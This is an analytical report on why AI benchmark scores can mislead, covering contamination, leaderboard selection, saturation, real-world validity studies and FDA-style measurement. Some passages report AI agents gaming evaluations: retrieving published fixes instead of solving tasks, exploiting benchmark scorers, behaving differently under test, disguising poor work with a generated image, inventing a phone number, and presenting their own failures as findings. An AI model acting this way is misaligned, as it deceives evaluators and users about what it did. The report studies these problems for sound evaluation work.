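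These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised their scores. The two faults also reinforce each other. If a test requires a name that the description omits, a model that has seen the original repair can pass, while a better programmer that hasn't will probably fail. Most of the tasks still unsolved near the top of the scale were flawed, so a higher score there was weak evidence of greater skill.

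### Training on the test task

A developer can also raise a model's score without using the test items, by training it on many similar questions. This is much like a student practising on old exam papers, and *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) does not treat it as malpractice. The paper examines how far such training explains the apparent progress of language models.

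They tested 56 open models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. Newer models might do better simply because their developers had used more computing power, so the team fitted the formula

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

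Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used to train it, $c$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, $r$ is the score from guessing and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The team then gave every model the same practice, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, which was not distinguishable from zero. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar practice. In a further experiment, older models given such practice outscored older models without it by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar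 to the original gaps between the old and new models.

Memorised test questions are a poor explanation for this pattern. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the team took each model's answer to be the one it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the text. When the team listed the same answers as options, newer models outscored older ones by about as much as on MMLU. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have done better in both formats.

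The study compares models at equal computing power and includes none from after 2024, so it does not mean that models have stopped improving.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Unlike practice, selective reporting changes only which results people see, not what a model can do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) investigated it on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The paper used records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could test many unreleased versions at once and publish a score only for the version they released. Meta had 27 unreleased versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

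The team, some of whom work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, tried the strategy on a small scale. They submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any provider test as many versions as the site has room for. It pointed out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. It estimated that testing in advance adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected this benefit to vanish as new votes came in after release. It also promised to label scores provisional until they had 2,000 new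 votes if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

The overlap between the intervals does not answer the criticism, because selective reporting exploits noise. Each copy's interval extended about 20 points either way, so its standard error was about 10. A company that tested 27 identical copies with independent errors of that size, and published only the best result, would get a rating about 20 points too high on average. More votes per copy would reduce the error, so LMArena's figure of 11 points is plausible for longer tests. A gain of either size would make little difference to a user, since a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons. But it can move a model up several places in the ranking where many models have nearly equal ratings.

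LMArena argues that choosing the best version helps users, which is partly true when the versions really differ. The programmer Simon Willison objected, in a comment on the site's first reply, that the practice still encourages companies to game the ranking and hides how their other versions did.

Companies with more models on the site also see more of what visitors ask, and can train on it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data. In another example of training on the test task, the team raised the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit elsewhere. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a model as the grader, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

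### Credit without the work

An agent may also pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Benchmarks that reuse old software bugs are vulnerable because the fixes were published long ago, and an agent with access to them can look up the answer. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured this on SWE-Bench Pro. An auditing agent read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged whether each had retrieved a known answer. According to gmagazine, the auditor did not know which attempts had passed. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

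Retrieved repairs accounted for about 55 of the agent's original 87 points (63%), but its score fell by only 14 points when it could not retrieve them, so it could apparently have completed most of those tasks on its own. The true effect could be larger, because the agent may still have remembered some repairs from its training, or smaller, because the restrictions may also have blocked documentation that a programmer would be free to consult. Cursor has an interest in the result because it has a competing model, but other testers could easily repeat the experiment.

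A group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for weaknesses in how benchmarks are scored. Tech and Finance Blog's *AI Agent Benchmarks in 2026* reports that the group's tool, BenchJack, found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. An agent that exploited them scored 100% on five of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified, without solving any tasks. The result shows that the scoring can be exploited, and the researchers do not accuse today's leading developers of cheating. The Cursor audit is better evidence of how a commercial model behaves when nobody has told it to cheat.

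Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If they then behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, their results are weaker evidence of how they behave in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tries to measure this problem.

### Saturation

Even an honest score is of little use for comparing the leading systems once a benchmark is saturated, with their scores bunched together, usually near the maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this in 60 text benchmarks, which they found mainly in developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each one they took the scores of the five best models and calculated

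$$S = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and $SE$ is the standard error of the difference between them. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. Nearly half of the benchmarks, 29 of the 60, had an index of at least 0.7, which the team counts as high.

That share depends heavily on how one estimates the noise. A few benchmarks in the sample were enormous, and to limit their influence the team calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. If the top five models score between 90% and 92% on 1,000 items, the team's index is 0.93 (very high), but with the usual standard error it would be 0.09 (low). When the team tried the usual formula on its own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order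 changed little. The study is therefore more reliable about which benchmarks are the most saturated than about how many are saturated. The index also ignores the distance to the maximum score, so it can be high when every model does equally badly on a benchmark, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years, a difference that could be due to chance. When the factors were analyzed together, age and number of items had the most consistent effects, though the effect of size is partly built into the saturation formula. Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the leading models after years of use. Hidden test data made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had any,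 too few to rule out a benefit.

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, saturated quickly even though experts wrote its problems and the problems were hidden. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), Astra also solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had corrected the faulty problems between the two tests, so the scores come from different versions. But 5% was far below the maximum score possible with the errors, so most of the rise must be real. As Akhtar and colleagues point out, saturation is good news when a benchmark is valid and models have mastered the task.

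### Hidden items, fresh items and retirement dates

Keeping a benchmark's items private protects it from contamination, but it can still become too easy as models improve. Tier 4's problems were not public, yet the benchmark lasted only 14 months. Private items are also seldom hidden from everyone. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%). These numbers are too small to prove much, but they give no sign that access raised the score.

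Keeping questions secret does not stop developers from training on the test task, because a developer who knows what kind of question to expect can prepare without seeing the items. This limit also applies to NIST's hidden-data programme. Outsiders must also trust testers more when testers hide more, a risk that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines for tests run by private companies. Developers could reduce the need for secrecy by publishing how much of each test their training data contain. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) documents that most do not, and that outsiders cannot measure the overlap without the data.

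Fresh items give similar protection and let everyone inspect them afterwards. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, uses new problems in each round and publishes them with the solutions and the referees' reports. In October 2026 five systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems. The best solved nine, two more than in the previous round, and at least one system solved each problem. New problems kept leaked questions out of the test, but they will also have to become harder if the test is to keep distinguishing the best systems. The test also takes a lot of work, with thirty experts meeting for two days to grade the answers. With only ten problems, chance could explain the gap between the best system and GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven on its own.

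A retirement date can stop people from quoting a benchmark's scores after they have lost their meaning, though it cannot keep the benchmark sound. Scale AI promised in 2024 to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Akhtar and colleagues advise organisers to set such rules when they design a benchmark. A rule based on scores seems safer than a date alone, since few people in July 2025 would have guessed how long Tier 4 would last. But a 95% rule would not have retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9% and flawed tests were lowering scores. Organisers also need to audit the items that leading models fail, and to check the records of successful attempts for signs that an agent exploited the scorer.

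Epoch AI has since tried problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer key to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a faulty proof gets no credit. Contamination is still possible, because existing papers may contain much of a solution. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and four other models solved none. Astra's lead could easily be luck, so the benchmark was too hard at launch to rank the leading models.

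## What scores say about performance in real use

Suppose that a model resolves 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where automatic tests decide whether it has repaired a software fault. No task leaked into its training data, and it did not cheat. A software company would like to conclude that the model can repair about 60% of the faults in its own products. That depends on the score's external validity, the degree to which a result found under test conditions holds outside them. The inference needs at least five premises:

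- **Items:** the test items resemble the real cases, and whatever counts as success on the test also counts as success in use.
- **System:** the company will use the system that was tested, with the same harness, settings and budget.
- **Users:** the people who work with the system get as much out of it as the testers did.
- **Errors:** mistakes cost what the scoring rule assumes, which usually means that they all cost the same.
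- **Conditions:** the cases, and the way people record and handle them, stay as they were during the test.

A false premise can make a score too low as well as too high. An agent that gets one attempt in a test may do better at work, where a colleague can point out its mistakes. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that benchmarks for knowledge work still largely follow the logic of older language tests, so a higher score does not reliably mean that a system does the work better. The evidence from coding, medicine and freelance projects is more mixed.

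### Patches that pass the tests

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench whether they would accept patches written by AI models. They reviewed 296 patches, most of which had passed the automatic tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

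Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

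Some rejected patches did not fix the fault or damaged other parts of the program. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests noticeably more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly more of its patches, because many of the additional passing patches fell short on code quality.

The study also does not meet the premise about the system, this time to the models' disadvantage. Its agents had one attempt at each patch, whereas programmers usually revise a patch after a review, and a deployed agent can do the same. METR thinks that better prompting would solve many of the quality problems, but it also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The result is good evidence that passing the tests differs from doing acceptable work. However, the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet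 4.5, is more than a year old, so the result is a poor estimate of how many patches from today's models a maintainer would refuse.

Some newer benchmarks score work against the maintainers' standard. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, which the company Cognition published in June. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each constructing its tasks and wrote a rubric for each task that covers more than correct behaviour.

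### Medical advice with and without people

A model may be able to produce the right answer and still fail to convey it to the person who asked. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they considered. Some consulted one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

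The table gives the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up.

| Model | Model alone, given the full scenario | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using a model. The models alone were correct about the course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them were correct in under 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

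Information was lost at two points in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message described only part of the problem. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 39% were correct, so people could barely tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

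Tests without human participants would not have predicted how well people did when using the models. Bean's team selected 236 exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The team also had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did badly on different scenarios. Their results also varied much less than those of real participants. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never.

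The accuracy figures treat all mistakes alike, even though some do more harm than others. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Lying down could be fatal, but it would count as one wrong answer, just like calling a doctor about a cold. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious their condition was.

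This is strong evidence about three models from 2024 but weaker evidence about current ones, whose questions to users may be better. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and a person in real pain might describe it in more detail or in less. Experts have had difficulty too. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system's help than without it, and worse than the system did alone.

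### Experienced developers

In early 2025, leading models could resolve between 40% and 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR ran a randomised trial to test how such models affected programmers' speed. According to Willison, it recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied tasks from their own open-source projects, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Of the 246 tasks, those on which AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Many people had assumed that such models were already saving programmers time, and the developers themselves had expected to be 24% faster. Afterwards they still believed that they had been 20% faster.

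A benchmark measures what a model does unaided on unfamiliar code. The people in this trial knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help. They also had to read and correct what the model wrote, which can slow down someone who is better at the task than the model, even when the model is quite good at it.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Both intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

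METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for a third of equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves about 17% of the total time, but the trial will show no saving if developers hold back every task that AI speeds up. METR's lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have added to the problem. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

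### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

The same software can be used in conditions that differ from those it was tested in. Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, developed a model that warns staff when a patient may be getting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, on a measure where chance scores 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before anyone had published a large independent test.

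*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Some of the gap between this result and the earlier evaluation may come from different definitions of sepsis, but a hospital still has to treat the patients who meet its own definition.

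A model's alert rate can also change within the same hospitals when conditions change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), also by Wong's group, found that daily alerts from Epic's model rose by 43% in early 2020, although the model had not changed and the number of patients fell by 35%. Many of the new patients had fever and fast breathing, which are signs of both sepsis and COVID-19. Epic released a revised version in 2022, so these figures apply to an older one, but any fixed alarm can be affected in the same way when the mix of patients changes.

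### Tests built from paid work

Another way to support the premise about items is to take them from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) consists of tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says that building GDPval took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars, but argues that it is still a poor guide to when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

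The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on complete freelance projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. Human evaluators compare the AI system's work on each project with what a professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the system's work is at least as good.

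GPT-5.2 scored very differently on the two benchmarks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the model matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, it scored 2.5%. The model's settings and tools differed, but the difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap. A GDPval task usually ends in a document, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require the model to operate design or video software and produce several files that fit together.

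Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, less than eight months after the benchmark appeared with a best rate of 2.5%. That is about 38 of the 240 projects, up from 6. The 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 20%, so the rise is far too large to be chance. Some of the rise came from better tools. The newer models ran in commercial coding agents, with a desktop full of professional software and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent also criticised each result until it had no more objections or the budget ran out. The 15.8% therefore doesn't measure how well the model would do if a customer typed the same brief into a chat window.

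The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an automated judge. The judge, which had been tuned on earlier models, gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% where people gave it 6.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8% where people gave it 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had disguised a crude 3D model by supplying an attractive picture from an image generator. An evaluator had to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, which an automated judge may not be able to do. The same caution applies to GDPval. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that people commonly quote results from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model.

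On the Remote Labor Index, models did not fail more often on projects that had taken professionals longer. METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete, is based on the assumption that they would. That assumption fits software tasks much better than the index's wider range of work, where a model may fail to transcribe music but produce in minutes digital art that would take a person hours.

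Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the benchmarks GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Professionals spend much of their time finding out what the client wants, which a written brief already states.

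Epoch AI tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of these results if a person had submitted them. The successors to those two models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short in Hong's November test.

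A score of 65% can overstate how much of the work is usable, because some failures make the rest unusable. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who believed that finding would have been better off without the report, yet the error can count as only one or two missed criteria on a rubric.

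Models also rarely succeed completely on AA-Briefcase, which gives them weeks' worth of scattered messages, meeting transcripts and data to work from. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

### Open-world evaluations

Even a benchmark of paid work runs in a closed setting with a fixed budget. Kapoor and colleagues propose complementing benchmarks with what they call open-world evaluation. Researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in the real world, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and study the records of what it did. The help matters because benchmarks can also underestimate agents. An agent that could finish a job may fail because it can't pass a website's check that the user is human.

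In the first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This meant signing the app, releasing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000. Development accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

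The records also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A benchmark that checked only whether the app was in the store would have recorded a full success. The team told Apple about its results four weeks before publishing them, because agents that can publish one app may soon submit apps in large numbers.

One success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed, since an agent with a true success rate of 5% could still succeed on its only attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests cannot rank models, are hard to repeat and can leave it unclear which work was the agent's and which the helper's. The tests are most useful to someone who needs early warning of what agents can do at their best. A company that wants to know whether an agent will work reliably in everyday use needs to test it many times without a helper.

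### Where scores did predict use

Breast cancer screening is a newer and more encouraging clinical case than sepsis. In *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2019), Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a program called Transpara on 2,652 past examinations. Its AUROC was 0.84, slightly above the average of 0.81 for the 101 radiologists who had read the same examinations. This suggested the program could take over some of the radiologists' work without missing more cancers.

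A Swedish trial then used a later version in routine screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reports results for about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each examination, as usual. For the other half, the program estimated the risk, and most examinations needed only one radiologist. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the second group and 5.0 in the first, with almost the same share of false alarms (1.5% and 1.4%). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings for the second group.

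Several assumptions that had failed elsewhere held here. The test used the same kind of examination as the screening programme, trained specialists worked with the program, and the organisers had planned exactly how they would use its output. Even so, nobody could have calculated the 44% from the earlier AUROC, which indicated only that the program would help.

Language model benchmarks have also been better at predicting which models do better in real use, and whether performance is improving, than at predicting by how much. The automated judge on the Remote Labor Index gave the newest models more than twice the scores that people did, but ranked the models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90). In METR's review, the maintainers accepted more patches from the later models, which also scored higher on SWE-bench. As coding scores rose during 2025, METR's estimates for developers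 who took part in both trials moved from a slowdown with AI to a probable speedup. A buyer can reasonably start with the benchmark when choosing between two models, but should not use its percentage to plan staffing.

### Whether the gaps shrink as models improve

Optimists about AI reply that most of these disappointing results come from old models, and that usefulness will catch up with the scores. There is good evidence for this. A researcher at Epoch AI who tried to automate his own work in February 2026 found that the models failed every task. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making. Removing a task that models have mastered also lowers the average score, so a test maintained in this way can understate progress.

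The chart task also suggests why a model can suddenly become useful. When a model meets 65% of the criteria, a person still has to find and fix its mistakes, which may take as long as doing the whole job themselves. Once it meets all of them nearly every time, the person can hand the task over. A small rise in the score near the top can therefore save more time than a large rise lower down.

Other results fit the reply less well. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index was roughly accurate for earlier models but very inaccurate for newer ones, probably because their work looked better than it was. METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the SWE-bench score, by 9.6 percentage points a year, which would mean a widening gap. But that estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points, and the difference was much smaller and far from statistically significant among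 models that were the best of their time. A gap in percentage points will also shrink automatically once a benchmark score is close to its maximum, because only performance in use still has room to rise.

How much a better model can narrow the gap between scores and real use depends on which premise has failed. A stronger model can learn a project's conventions and ask someone with a severe headache the questions a doctor would ask. But Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher medical scores will lead to better results for users, and testing that would take another trial with real people. Improving the model does even less to settle the premise about errors, because a hospital that buys a better sepsis alarm still has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each case found.

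## How regulators measure performance

A regulator deciding whether a company may sell a medical test must establish that the product is good enough for its purpose, and may have to defend that conclusion in court. The measurement therefore needs a named product with a stated use, a defined quantity, a fixed protocol, an acceptance threshold, a rule for handling uncertainty, a tester who is accountable for the result, and checks after approval.

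*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a measurement that had nearly all of these. The trial tested IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. The results helped persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise IDx-DR in 2018 as the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the images.

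| Element | In the IDx-DR trial |
|---|---|
| Product and use | One locked version of the program with one model of camera, for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
| Quantity | Sensitivity and specificity, per person, for disease beyond the mild stage |
| Protocol | Two photographs per eye, taken by ordinary staff at ten primary care practices, with a limit on repeat attempts |
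| Acceptance threshold | Sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5% |
| Rule for uncertainty | The data had to rule out lower values, with at most a 2.5% risk of error for each measure |
| Accountable tester | One outside firm managed the data, and another held the program and results where the maker could not reach them |
| Checks after approval | Not part of the trial |

### The decision rule

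Suppose that a regulator requires the lower 95% confidence bound of a product's sensitivity to exceed 85%. If the product finds a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ cases, the bound is roughly

$$L = \hat{p} - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because the regulator is guarding against an error in one direction only, approving a product whose sensitivity is too low.

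| Cases found | Sensitivity | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 86.5% | Pass |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 83.0% | Fail |

The second product may be as good as the first, but its maker has not tested it on enough people to show this. The rule places the burden of that uncertainty on the maker rather than on patients.

The regulator also has to fix the formula in advance, because a company that could choose its method after seeing the data would choose a lenient one. A stricter method, which uses exact binomial probabilities and allows for error in both directions, puts the lower bound for 180 of 200 just under 85%, so the first product would fail too.

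Good products can also fail by chance. With 200 cases, a product has to find at least 178 to pass, and one with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail more than a quarter of the time. With 800 cases, it would almost never fail. Makers therefore have a reason to run large trials, which they would not have if passing depended on the score alone.

When failures are rare, a test may find none. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. For 3,000 trials, this chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about one in a thousand, so 3,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million, at the same confidence level, takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

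### The eye test's results

The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people, of whom 819 had fully analysable results. Of these 819, 198 had the disease, and the program flagged 173 of them. After a planned statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both lower limits were above the thresholds, which were 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity.

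Abràmoff and colleagues also write that the program exceeded endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. For sensitivity, only the estimate exceeded its endpoint. The lower limit was 81.8%, so the program would have failed the 85% rule in the example above. The trial's statistical plan treated 85% as the expected performance and 75% as the level to rule out. Readers of a claim that a product "exceeded 85%" therefore need to know whether it refers to the estimate or the lower limit.

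Missing results could have made the program look better than it was. Forty people had no usable expert diagnosis. When the team assumed the program was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, which still passed. The program rejected the photographs of another 33 people as too poor to judge, and ten of these people had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would give a sensitivity of 83%, though a careful clinic would presumably send such patients to a specialist.

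The program's sensitivity in the trial was 87%, compared with 97% for an almost identical version on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a harder comparison. In the laboratory, experts had judged the same flat photographs as the program. In the trial, a specialist reading centre used wider, stereoscopic photographs taken by certified photographers, while the program used pictures taken by staff with four hours of training and no previous experience of photographing eyes. The trial also enrolled patients as they came forward, which reduced the risk of an unusually easy sample. The program still compares well with ophthalmologists, whose average sensitivity against the same standard ranged from 33% to 73% in earlier studies.

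The maker paid for the trial and helped design it, with advice from the FDA. As safeguards against the maker's influence, the people who graded the photographs did not see the program's output, and nobody analysed the results before the trial ended.

The authorisation covers the whole product, including the camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the maker ran at eight practices in 2023, when it paired an improved version of the program with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker also accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, an unusual arrangement that gives it another reason not to overstate performance.

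### Change control plans

Few AI devices go through a trial like this before reaching the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised devices, most of which came through the 510(k) procedure. This requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, so the older product largely sets the standard. The procedure saves time when the older product is good. But a device that is slightly worse than its predecessor can become the standard for the next one, and small losses in performance could add up.

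FDA review also assumes that a device will stay much the same after approval, but developers want to keep improving software. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts, and the current version, from August 2025, keeps them. The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For an eye test, the plan might allow yearly retraining on newer photographs, but not a new use such as detecting glaucoma.

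The testing part should state the metrics, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria in advance. The maker keeps the test data away from the people training the program, and compares the new version with both the original device and the latest one. The comparison with the original can reveal small losses of accuracy that add up over several updates. If a change misses its criteria, the maker records the failure and does not release it.

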